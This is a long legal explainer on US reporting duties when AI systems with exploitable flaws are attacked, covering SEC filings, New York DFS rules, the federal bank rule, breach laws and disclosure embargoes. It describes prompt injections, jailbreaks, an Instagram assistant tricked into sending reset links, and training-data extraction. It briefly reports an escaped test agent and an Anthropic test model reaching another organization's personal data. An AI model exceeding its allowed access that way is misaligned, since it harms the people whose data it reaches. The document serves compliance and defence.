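A company can postpone an Item 1.05 filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the filing was due, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the delay can be extended by up to another 60 days, but only for a national-security risk. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires an SEC order. The only other delay the rules allow is for a telecommunications company that must report a breach of certain customer records to the Secret Service and the FBI. It can hold back its SEC filing for up to seven business days after notifying them, if it tells the SEC in writing.

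The delay could matter for an AI flaw with no fix. Under Justice Department guidelines from December 2023, a delay may be justified if an attack used a technique with no well-known remedy and disclosure could lead to more attacks. For example, criminals might steal patient records from a listed hospital chain through a prompt injection that also works on other hospitals' AI assistants. But the chain can leave the technique out of its filing, so it would have to explain why disclosing the theft alone would be dangerous. A researcher's embargo does not extend the deadline.

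The Attorney General's decision delays only the Item 1.05 filing. It doesn't allow the company to make false statements or executives to trade on the secret.

### Could the SEC repeal the rules?

In May 2025, banking associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching rule for foreign companies, in a request the SEC published as *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. On April 10, 2026, five financial trade associations asked it to rescind Item 106 as well (Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026)).

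The SEC may be receptive to the request. Paul Atkins became its chair in April 2025, and Republican appointees now hold a majority. Two of them, Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed the rules when the SEC adopted them in 2023, according to a DLA Piper article on LexBlog. Repeal would remove the four-day deadline but not the ban on fraud or the duty to describe material risks, which are the parts of securities law most likely to apply to an unexploited flaw.

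Despite this pressure, both cybersecurity items remain in force, and by early December 2026 the SEC did not appear to have proposed repealing either. In May it proposed optional semiannual reporting, changes to public offerings and simpler reporting for many companies (PLI's *Two Major ACT (Advance, Clarify and Transform) Proposed Rules*). On November 13 it proposed changes to Regulation S-K's rules on executive pay (Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

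## What must banks and insurers report when an AI system they use has a flaw?

A bank or insurer must notify a regulator once an attack through a flaw in its AI assistant has done enough harm, but not merely because someone has found the flaw. Of the two main sets of rules, New York's cybersecurity regulation covers theft of customer data as well as disruption, while the federal banking agencies' 36-hour rule mostly covers disruption. Both apply to the financial firm that uses the model, whoever trained it.

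### Events and incidents in New York

DFS's regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to anyone who needs a license or similar authorization under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. It usually doesn't cover banks with a national charter.

NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) distinguishes cybersecurity events from cybersecurity incidents. An event is any "act or attempt", even a failed one, to get into a computer system or its data without permission, or to disrupt or misuse either. This definition is much broader than those in CIRCIA and the SEC's rules. A customer's attempt to jailbreak an insurer's chatbot into writing malware is probably a cybersecurity event even if the chatbot refuses.

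Firms don't have to report most events. An event becomes an incident only if it happens at the firm, an affiliate or a third-party service provider, and meets at least one of these tests:

- Government notice: it affects the firm and requires the firm to notify a government body or other supervisor.
- Operations: it has a reasonable likelihood of materially harming a material part of the firm's normal operations.
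- Ransomware: it puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems.

Under section 500.17, the firm must notify DFS as promptly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred. It must then answer DFS's questions and send material new information. A firm that pays an extortionist must tell DFS within 24 hours and explain the payment in writing within 30 days.

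The government-notice test applies to incidents of any size. If another law requires an insurer to tell a state attorney general about a theft of 50 customers' records, the insurer must also tell DFS, and DFS's shorter deadline applies even if the other law allows a month. Once CIRCIA's rule is in force, a report to CISA will also trigger the duty to notify DFS.

A flaw that nobody has tried to exploit does not count as an event under Part 500, but the regulation still requires most firms to test their systems' defenses at least once a year, keep track of new vulnerabilities, and fix them in a timely way, starting with the riskiest. The chief information security officer must also tell the board or senior officers about material cybersecurity issues.

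DFS could learn about an unrepaired flaw from a firm's annual filing, due each April 15. The firm must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 in the previous calendar year or admit that it didn't and describe the failure. A bank that left a serious prompt injection weakness open in early 2027 might have to admit noncompliance, but not until April 2028.

Very small firms, such as an insurance broker with five employees, can claim an exemption from the testing and repair duties, but they still have to report incidents.

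### DFS's letters about AI

DFS declined to add a separate AI section when it amended Part 500 in 2023, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*. DFS said it expected firms to include AI in their risk assessments and cybersecurity programs. It has since published several letters about AI, none of which adds a reporting duty.

The October 2024 letter went to the more than 3,000 firms that DFS regulates (Insurance Journal, 2024). Its discussion of firms' own AI systems is most relevant here. Eversheds Sutherland's *AI at the gate* highlights two dangers in it: weaknesses in the AI supply chain and the pooling of data to build AI products. A single flaw can expose far more customer records when an assistant has access to one large pool of them. But Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry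 Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that the letter imposes no new requirements.

In October 2025 DFS wrote about outside suppliers and included AI providers among its examples, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *NYDFS clarifies expectations for third-party cybersecurity risk management* (2025). Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, said firms that use such suppliers must keep appropriate controls of their own (Insurance Journal, *NY Insurance Regulator Warns of Cyber Threats From Third-Party Service Providers*, 2025).

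DFS issued two more letters on May 21, 2026. In one, it warned that frontier models could help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, and urged firms to consider repairing vulnerabilities sooner, testing AI-generated code more thoroughly, and working with critical suppliers on significant vulnerabilities. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model probably prompted that letter, according to *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026). In the other letter, DFS recommended precautions for any period of heightened cyber threat, whether or not AI was the cause.

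These letters could still matter in an enforcement case. Sidley notes that DFS has cited earlier letters in consent orders, the settlements that end its investigations. A bank that ignored the advice and then suffered an attack would find it harder to argue that its precautions had been adequate.

### The federal 36-hour rule

Since May 2022, banks have had to follow a notification rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly adopted. The rule does not cover insurers. The OCC's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023), defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that results in "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

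The bank has to report the incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded one of three things, or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's ability to carry out its ordinary operations or serve a material portion of its customers;
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value;
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

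The bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that such an incident has occurred. A phone call or email is enough.

The agencies explain in the Federal Register's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) that they first proposed a broader definition of a computer-security incident, which included potential harm and violations of acceptable-use policies. Many jailbreaks would have met that definition because they break the terms on which a bank offers its assistant, but the bank would have had to report only those that could materially disrupt it. After banks and others objected, the agencies removed potential harm and policy violations from the definition. They also said that a near miss counts only if it does actual harm, and that a bank need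 not report disruption that is "merely possible, or within imagination".

The federal rule can require banks to report accidents. One of the agencies' examples is a failed system upgrade that locks out large numbers of customers and employees. If a developer's update made a bank's assistant corrupt payment instructions and forced the bank to shut down its app, the bank might have to notify its regulator even though nobody had attacked it. Part 500 probably wouldn't apply, since it defines a cybersecurity event as an act or attempt to gain access to, disrupt or misuse an information system.

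Federally insured credit unions must notify their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable cyber incident has occurred. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers mortgage lenders and many other nonbank financial firms. Since May 13, 2024 (CSBS, 2024), it has required them to give notice within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorization.

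### Is an AI developer a bank service provider?

The federal rule also applies directly to some of a bank's suppliers. A bank service provider must warn each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. The provider must tell a contact the bank has chosen or, if there is none, the bank's chief executive and chief information officer.

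No agency appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer that supplies a bank is such a provider. FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) limits the duty to services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, a federal law that lets regulators examine certain work that outside companies do for banks. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* lists data processing, internet banking and mobile banking among these services. A developer whose model answers account questions and starts payments inside a bank's app therefore looks like a provider. The case is much weaker for the developer of a general chatbot that bank employees use to draft emails.

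A bank may also buy its assistant from a software company that rents the model from a developer. Because the bank is then the software company's customer, the developer could argue that it has no duty to warn the bank, even if the developer's own outage caused the problem.

Even a developer that clearly counts as a provider has no federal duty to warn the bank of a flaw, or of a data leak that doesn't disrupt the service. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover any supplier with access to bank customers' information or systems, but the agencies kept the narrower definition.

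Under Part 500, a third-party service provider is an unaffiliated, nongovernmental supplier that holds, processes or can access a firm's nonpublic information through its services. The definition covers a developer that runs an assistant on its own servers and receives customers' files. It usually doesn't cover a developer that only delivers weights for the bank to run on its own computers, but in that case an attack on the assistant would happen at the bank.

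### One assistant in three stages

A hypothetical bank has a New York charter, 500,000 customers and the FDIC as its federal regulator. The AI assistant in its mobile app uses a model on a developer's servers and can open customers' files. Hidden text in an uploaded document can make the assistant show one customer another customer's file.

| Stage | Report to DFS | Report to the FDIC |
|---|---|---|
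| A researcher tests the flaw | None | None |
| Attackers read 2,000 customers' files | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | As soon as possible, under older guidance; the 36-hour rule probably doesn't apply |
| Attackers shut the assistant down for a day | Within 72 hours of that determination, if the outage was likely to do material harm to operations | Within 36 hours of determining that it materially disrupted banking, or was reasonably likely to |

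In the first stage, the researcher opens two accounts and gets the assistant to show him one while he is logged in to the other. If the bank did not invite the test, it is probably a cybersecurity event, but it meets none of the three criteria for an incident. It isn't reportable under the federal rule either, because he saw only his own information. If he had opened even one stranger's file, the bank would have to consider whether the state's breach law required it to notify the attorney general. If so, the test could also be reportable to DFS.

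The bank does have to repair the flaw in a timely way. It should also search its logs for earlier attacks, because Part 500 requires a firm's cybersecurity program to detect cybersecurity events.

In the second stage, criminals use the same method to read 2,000 files containing Social Security numbers. State law requires the bank to notify the attorney general as well as the customers, so the theft meets Part 500's government-notice test. If the bank determines this at noon on Tuesday, it must notify DFS by noon on Friday.

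The 36-hour rule probably doesn't apply, because the files belonged to 0.4% of customers and everyone could still bank normally. The bank should still report the theft to the FDIC, because under separate guidance the banking agencies expect a bank to tell its regulator as soon as possible about unauthorized access to sensitive customer information. The 36-hour rule could also apply if the bank had to take its whole app offline to stop the theft.

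In the third stage, attackers flood the assistant with instructions that crash it, and it stays down from Friday morning until Saturday. If customers can still use the rest of the app, the phone line and the branches, the bank probably doesn't have to notify the FDIC. It might still have to notify DFS, because customer service could be a material part of the bank's normal operations even while people can get to their money.

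The answer is clearer if the attack also locks most customers out of their accounts. The federal agencies' examples of reportable incidents include attacks that disrupt account access for more than about four hours. If the bank determines at 1 p.m. on Friday that it has a reportable incident, the FDIC must receive notice by 1 a.m. on Sunday. Because the bank must notify the FDIC, the outage also meets Part 500's government-notice test. The DFS notice is due by 1 p.m. on Monday if the bank made both determinations at the same time. Both rules cover harm that is reasonably likely, so the bank cannot wait for the outage to end before deciding.

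A bank that files a mistaken notice faces little risk from federal regulators. The agencies encouraged banks to call if in doubt and said they generally did not expect to take supervisory action over an honest mistake.

### The other test cases

The bank's first and second stages correspond to the reported jailbreak and the exploited assistant. In the misused model case, where criminals attack a bank with someone else's model, the bank has the same duties as after any other attack. If an escaped test agent breaks into the bank, the bank again reports according to the effect on its data and operations. An agent that exceeds its orders might not be committing an "act or attempt" as Part 500 means it, but a bank would be unwise to rely on that argument if customers' files are missing.

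A bank does not have to report a newly discovered capability in a model it uses. Under Part 500, it must reassess its risks if the discovery materially changes them, and DFS's May 2026 letters suggest that a model's hacking skill could do so. A theft of the developer's weights matters to the bank mainly if the thief also took information about the bank's customers, or if the stolen model was trained on that information. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the bank would need to know what data the developer used.

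### When the supplier stays silent

Part 500 requires a firm to have policies for checking its suppliers and, where applicable, guidelines on what their contracts should contain. Among other subjects, the guidelines cover the supplier's notice to the firm of a cybersecurity event "directly impacting" the firm's systems or the nonpublic information that the supplier holds. The duty falls on the firm, and DFS can't use Part 500 to make an unlicensed developer answer the firm's questions. DFS's RAISE Act office supervises large frontier developers, but for different purposes.

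A contract clause that follows Part 500's wording would still leave out most flaws. If the researcher had sent his findings to the developer instead of the bank, no event would have directly affected the bank, and the developer could have repaired the model without telling any customer. Alvarez and colleagues advise firms to require suppliers by contract to give timely notice of cybersecurity events. A bank that relies on an AI assistant has good reason to ask for more, including notice of any prompt injection that works against its setup, the date of the repair, and access to the relevant logs.

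Even without that help, the bank's own database should record which files the assistant opened, when, and for which customer's session. These records may be enough to count the 2,000 victims, but they may not show what the attackers typed, whether the weakness lay in the model or in the bank's connections to it, or whether the same method had worked at other banks.

The bank's deadlines start when it determines for itself that an incident has occurred, so if its records show that strangers read customers' files, it must report without waiting for the developer to explain how. In the first notice, the bank can say that the cause is unknown and that the developer has not replied. It must then give DFS material new information as it obtains it, and DFS may ask for details that only the developer has. Part 500 also requires most firms' incident response plans to cover root cause analysis, which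 the bank may be unable to finish without the developer.

If the attack happened entirely on the developer's servers, the bank may have no records of it. Suppose thieves copied customers' conversations with the assistant, and the bank learned of it three months later from a newspaper because the developer had said nothing. The bank's 72 hours would start only once it determined that the theft was an incident, so it would not have missed the deadline. But DFS could ask whether, before sending the developer customers' information, the bank had checked its security and tried to get a contract clause requiring notice of attacks. DFS could treat a failure to follow Part 500's supplier rules as a violation in itself.

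## When does exploiting a model flaw trigger a data breach notice?

A business usually has to send breach notices when an outsider uses a flaw in its AI assistant to get customers' Social Security numbers, medical records or similar information. The flaw alone doesn't trigger a notice, and neither does a jailbreak that only makes the model answer questions it is meant to refuse. The law is least clear when a model repeats personal information it memorized in training, because legislators wrote the breach laws with files and databases in mind.

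### What counts as a breach

Every state has its own breach law. California's is section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, which GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces as last amended. New York's is section 899-aa of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025).

| | California | New York |
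|---|---|---|
| What must happen | Someone acquires the data without authorization | Someone accesses or acquires the data without authorization |
| Information covered | A name with a listed item, or login details | Any identifying information with a listed item, or login details |
| Deadline for telling the people affected | 30 days from discovery or notification | 30 days from discovery |
| Extra time to work out the scope | Yes | No |
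| Notice to state offices | Attorney General, if more than 500 residents are due a notice | Attorney General, Department of State and state police, if any resident is due one |

Both lists include Social Security and driver's license numbers, medical and health-insurance information, biometric data used to identify people, and financial account numbers, usually with the code that opens the account. California adds others, such as passport numbers and genetic data. Login details are a username or email address with a password or security answer that would open an online account. Neither list includes phone numbers, home addresses or dates of birth. So a chatbot that tells a stranger where a customer lives and what she buys has not caused a breach under these laws.

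New York's law covers access, which matters when an intruder reads records inside a company's system without copying them. This matters less for a chatbot, because its answer is already a copy on the user's device. Neither state requires notice for encrypted information if the key is safe, but this rarely helps a company whose assistant leaks data, because the assistant has to read the files in decrypted form and answers in plain text.

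New York adopted its 30-day limit in December 2024 and, as LexBlog explains, removed the allowance for companies still assessing a breach's scope. California's 30-day limit took effect on January 1, 2026. Suppose a company discovers on March 1 that its assistant has emailed out the medical records of 600 Californians and 40 New Yorkers. It must tell them all by March 31, and if it waits until that day, the California Attorney General must receive a sample notice by April 15. If poor logs make it hard to tell which files the assistant opened, California allows the company more time to find out, but New York doesn't.

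Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must also follow the federal HIPAA rules, which cover most identifiable health information and allow at most 60 days to notify patients. A hospital that reports a breach to the federal health secretary must tell New York's attorney general within five business days, even if the information isn't on the state's list.

### Information that a model memorized

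A model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them, even though it doesn't store the data as files. GPT-J-6B, an openly available model, was trained partly on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent it 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails.

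Other results suggest a smaller risk. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data, in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Many of the phone numbers came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a nearly identical fax number. When the researchers controlled for such clues, the rate fell almost to zero.

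Leaks may be more common when a company trains a model further on its own files. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that a model trained further on Enron emails reproduced up to 6.33% of the email addresses in them and 4.56% of the phone numbers. The same method recovered 0.11% and 0.05% from emails the model had never seen, so lucky guesses explain very little of the leak.

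A company that tests its model only in English could also underestimate the problem. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) recovered personal details after translating the surrounding English text into four other languages. But recovery dropped sharply when they paraphrased the text. They also needed a long passage of it, and an attacker who has that passage may already have the document.

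These studies counted email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, none of which is on either state's list. A memorized record could require a notice only if it contained something more sensitive, such as a named person's diagnosis.

Suppose a clinic trains a chatbot on its patient notes, and the chatbot tells a visitor about another patient's illness. The clinic's duty to notify depends first on whether the notes were still "computerized data" once they existed only in the model's weights. Neither statute defines the term, but both cover encrypted information when the thief also has the key, so information doesn't have to be readable in the form in which a company stores it. If the right question reliably produces the diagnosis, the weights hold that information in a practical sense, though the clinic could argue that weights are numbers for predicting text and that nobody can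 look up a patient in them. The clinic couldn't call the weights encrypted, because California's definition requires an accepted security technology and training is not one.

The visitor has probably also acquired the information. He had permission to use the chatbot, but not to receive another patient's diagnosis. The clinic therefore has a weak case for not giving notice.

The case for a notice is much weaker if a developer trained a general model on public web pages and the model repeats a Social Security number that someone posted on a forum. A breach must compromise the security, confidentiality or integrity of information that the business maintains, and the developer could argue that the number was no longer confidential. The developer couldn't rely on the exclusion for public information, which covers only government records. That exclusion might apply to the Enron emails, since a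 federal energy regulator released them. No court or state attorney general appears to have ruled on whether a model reciting its training data can be a breach.

Before notifying anyone, a company also has to know that the information is real, because models readily invent plausible account numbers. Even an exact match with the training data may not prove that the model memorized the text, according to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which recommends comparing the result with similar text from outside the training data. That comparison matters less for a breach notice than for research, because a patient whose diagnosis is shown to a stranger has the same complaint whether the model memorized it or guessed it. But if the model only guessed, the company could say that no data left its systems.

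### An assistant that gives away access

The answer is much clearer when an assistant can open a company's files and an attacker tricks it into sending them out. The files are computerized data, the company maintains them, and the attacker ends up with a copy. The attacker had no permission to have the files, so it doesn't help the company to argue that nobody broke in because the assistant had permission to open them.

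The best-documented recent case involved Instagram, whose owner, Meta, used an AI assistant to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked the assistant to send a password-reset link to their own email address, and it did, because the system failed to check that the address belonged to the account. They could then log in to any account that didn't use two-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone.

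The abuse began around April 17, 2026, and Meta discovered it on May 31. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the attackers might have seen contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and linked accounts, though Meta did not know what they had opened. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and gives June 19 as the date they were notified, which was 19 days after Meta discovered the abuse. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) adds that Instagram had reportedly begun sending some users password-reset alerts in early June.

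Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It called this count an upper limit because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, citing the New York Times, reports that thousands of other users had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles.

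Meta's letter does not say which legal provision required the notice, and it isn't obvious which one did. Most of the information it lists would not trigger a notice in California or New York, although private messages could contain information that would. The login category fits better, since the attackers had a username and a working password, but they had chosen the password themselves rather than taking it from Meta. A company in this position has little to gain from arguing that this exempts it from giving notice, because users need to know that a stranger has been in their accounts.

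Meta also said that the AI tool "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate code. The duty to notify doesn't depend on whether the weakness was in the model, the filters or the program that sent the emails, because both statutes define a breach by what happened to the data. The location of the weakness may still matter to engineers and in a lawsuit.

### Developer, deployer or both?

Both states require the business that owns or licenses the data to tell the people affected. A business that only maintains the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately, and in New York no later than 30 days after discovery. Neither statute mentions the maker of the faulty software.

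| What happened | Who tells the people affected | Who else must give notice |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer's assistant sends out files from the retailer's database | Retailer | Usually nobody |
| Thieves take the retailer's customer conversations from the developer's servers | Retailer | Developer tells the retailer |
| Attackers exploit a downloaded model on the retailer's own computers | Retailer | Nobody |
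| Attackers exploit an assistant that a developer offers to its own users | Developer | Nobody |
| A general model repeats information from the public web | Unclear | Unclear |

In the first row, the retailer's files may pass through the developer's servers on their way to the attacker. If the developer keeps copies in its logs, it is probably maintaining the data and should tell the retailer what it knows. If it deletes the files immediately, it could argue that it never maintained the data. A developer that supplies only the weights has no duty, even if the weakness came from its own training and it knows that the same attack works on 200 other retailers.

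The last row is unclear because a developer that copied a web page doesn't own the personal information on it in any ordinary sense. If the developer only maintains the information, it would have to notify the owner, which might be a forum that closed years ago.

When a supplier holds the data, a California retailer has 30 days from the supplier's notice to tell its customers, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). New York's rule is harder to apply because it gives the data's owner 30 days after "the breach has been discovered" without specifying who must discover it. If a developer took 30 days to tell a retailer and the retailer then took its own 30 days, customers could wait two months. The state could argue that the retailer's 30 days began when the developer discovered the breach, but then the retailer would have had no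 time left when it first heard of it.

A break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, shows how the information can arrive in pieces. The attackers used internal credentials, not a model flaw, to obtain transcripts of conversations with the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the break-in as Fireworks' second security incident.

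UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks alerted its partners on November 2, when the breach seemed to involve only synthetic test data, and warned them on November 6 that real customer records might have leaked. The list of compromised data was final on November 8, and Notion began telling customers the next day. If the transcripts contained listed information about Californians, the 30-day notice period most plausibly started on November 6, when Notion had reason to think real people's data was involved. The deadline would then have been December 6.

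It is uncertain whether state law required any notices. Most of the records had no names or workspace numbers attached, but they contained whatever users had typed. A transcript in which an employee pasted a client's name and Social Security number would count as personal information under those laws. The employee's company, not Notion, might own that information, so notice could have to pass from Fireworks to Notion to the company before it reached the client.

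### When a researcher opens someone else's record

A researcher may cause a breach by proving that an assistant leaks data. Both states make an exception when "an employee or agent" of the business obtains the information in good faith for the purposes of the business, provided that nobody then misuses it or discloses it without authorization. New York's exception also covers good-faith access to the information.

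A security firm that a company hires to attack its assistant is probably the company's agent. An independent researcher who finds the flaw probably isn't, even if he means well. The status of a researcher in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, is less clear. The company has invited his work and benefits from it, but most programs don't permit participants to read real customers' records. If he goes beyond the program's rules, the company can hardly claim that he was acting for it.

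In March 2026, the security firm Codewall reported that its AI agent had broken into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, within two hours. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the flaw as a type of database weakness known for decades. The agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of learning of them, and an outside investigation found no evidence that the researcher had accessed client data.

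That finding matters because being able to read records is different from reading them. One security analyst thought Codewall's account blurred the two. A company should look for signs that someone viewed, used or altered the information under New York law, or took it under California law. If Codewall's agent did read a listed item about a New Yorker, McKinsey would have had to argue that the agent was working on its behalf. Codewall said it had followed McKinsey's public disclosure policy, but The Decoder doubted that the policy covered systematically reading a live database.

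New York has a second exception, for an inadvertent disclosure by people authorized to access the information. The business must reasonably conclude that misuse or financial harm is unlikely, and keep a written record of its reasons for five years. If more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must also send those reasons to the attorney general within ten days. The exception fits an employee who emails a file to the wrong colleague better than a researcher who deliberately gets an AI assistant to reveal personal data. California's statute has no equivalent, so a researcher's promise to delete a stranger's medical record doesn't remove the duty to notify.

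The exceptions are more useful when a company's own staff see the data. In another incident at Meta, an engineer followed an AI agent's faulty advice, and colleagues without permission could access sensitive user data for more than two hours (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* attributes this to The Information). Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. An engineer who came across a record while doing his job would normally fall within the good-faith exception, but one who went looking for his neighbor's messages would not.

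If a researcher opens only his own records, as in the two-account test of the hypothetical bank's assistant, the company does not have to send anyone a breach notice. In September 2026, Meta added a clearer safety warning to Muse, its personal AI agent, after an outside researcher reported a flaw through its bug bounty program. The flaw could have let an attacker reach the emails and files in a user's cloud workspace. Mehraj says in *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* that the flaw had not previously been disclosed. If nobody exploited it, neither state's law required Meta to tell its users.

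### The other test cases

Discovering a capability in a model exposes no personal data, so it requires no breach notice. If criminals use the model to steal personal data from another company, that company notifies its customers, and the developer has no duty under the breach laws. Spain's data protection authority took a similar approach to the first breach by an autonomous AI agent reported to it. The attacked organization filed the report, and an official cautioned that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026).

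When an escaped test agent breaks into a company's systems, that company also has the first duty to consider a notice. For example, one of Anthropic's test models accessed someone's personal data in another organization's system. Even though an AI agent is not a person, an "unauthorized person" usually does acquire the data, because what the agent reads ends up in the logs of its developer, a legal person with no permission to have it.

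If the clinic's chatbot could recite patients' diagnoses, a thief who copied its weights would have all the memorized notes and unlimited time to extract them. The clinic would probably have to notify any patient whose information it reasonably believed the thief could now obtain, unless the weights were encrypted and the key was safe. To identify those patients, the clinic would have to attack its own model and see whose notes came out.

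## What happens when a reporting deadline falls inside a disclosure embargo?

The company has to meet the deadline, because an embargo is a private arrangement and does not excuse anyone from a duty under a statute or regulation. Most mandatory reports go confidentially to a government office and need not explain how to exploit the flaw, so the company can file them without breaking the embargo. An SEC filing or a letter to customers makes it public that something has happened, and other people may then look for the cause.

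### How long researchers keep quiet

Researchers keep a flaw secret so that the product's maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. They also set a publication date because some makers would otherwise not fix the flaw. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw. CERT/CC may also privately warn operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk, so even a traditional embargo allows some disclosure before publication.

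The best-known embargo is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team gives other companies to fix flaws it finds in their products. Until recently the team added up to 30 days for users to install the fix. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish the flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the flaw was still there. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She said that AI helps attackers find the same flaws independently and lets them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

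Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws the company finds in other people's software. For reports from January 1, 2027, the usual 90-day disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, and may allow seven more if the maker is working on a fix, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

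OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publishing a flaw. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent, but it may publish without it if there is credible evidence of exploitation or if the law requires publication. It may also tell CISA about the flaw without the maker's agreement.

### What AI developers ask of researchers

Different terms apply when an outsider finds a flaw in an AI developer's own products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers ordinary security flaws in the company's systems. Researchers must not tell the public or a third party about a flaw until Anthropic gives them written notice, but they may report similar flaws to other companies. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, though Anthropic invites reports of them by email. Anthropic's public bug bounty terms, issued in May 2026, are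 much the same.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that reliably extract dangerous biological information, through a separate program that requires a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may not discuss a jailbreak outside the program without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI (2026) offers up to $50,000 through a similar private program that also requires an NDA. The NDA for an earlier version of that program covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)).

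Unlike an embargo, these NDAs may have no end date. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, object that such agreements can indefinitely stop researchers from warning governments or other developers. They praise Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber jailbreak program, which requires no NDA and lets researchers tell other affected companies (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

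An NDA with a researcher doesn't conflict with the reporting deadlines, because the reporting laws put the duty to report on companies. It could still discourage the researcher from using a state's public reporting portal. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who warned the authorities about a serious danger, but few researchers would want to rely on that. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover these researchers.

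Jailbreaks also fit the embargo system less well than ordinary software flaws. A software maker knows the researcher will eventually publish, but a responsible researcher might never publish a jailbreak that produces chemical weapons instructions. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed such a jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply.

### Which reports break an embargo?

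| Duty | Who receives the report | Effect on an embargo | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | State offices | Usually none | Exempt from state public-records laws, but officials may share reports within government |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | CISA, then other federal agencies | Usually none | Exempt from public-records laws, with limits on use in enforcement |
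| Federal bank notification rule | The bank's federal regulator | Usually none | The regulators' confidentiality rules |
| DFS cybersecurity regulation | DFS | Usually none | Exemptions in New York law for information from regulated firms |
| SEC's Item 1.05 | The public | Reveals the incident | None, but the company may omit technical details |
| State breach laws | The people affected and often state offices | Reveals the incident | None, but the notice need not explain the method |

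These laws rarely require a report if nobody has exploited the flaw, so a deadline seldom conflicts with an embargo. Once someone exploits the flaw, the embargo would normally be shortened. The conflict is therefore most serious in the first few weeks after someone discovers an attack, especially if several developers' models share the flaw and some developers still have no fix.
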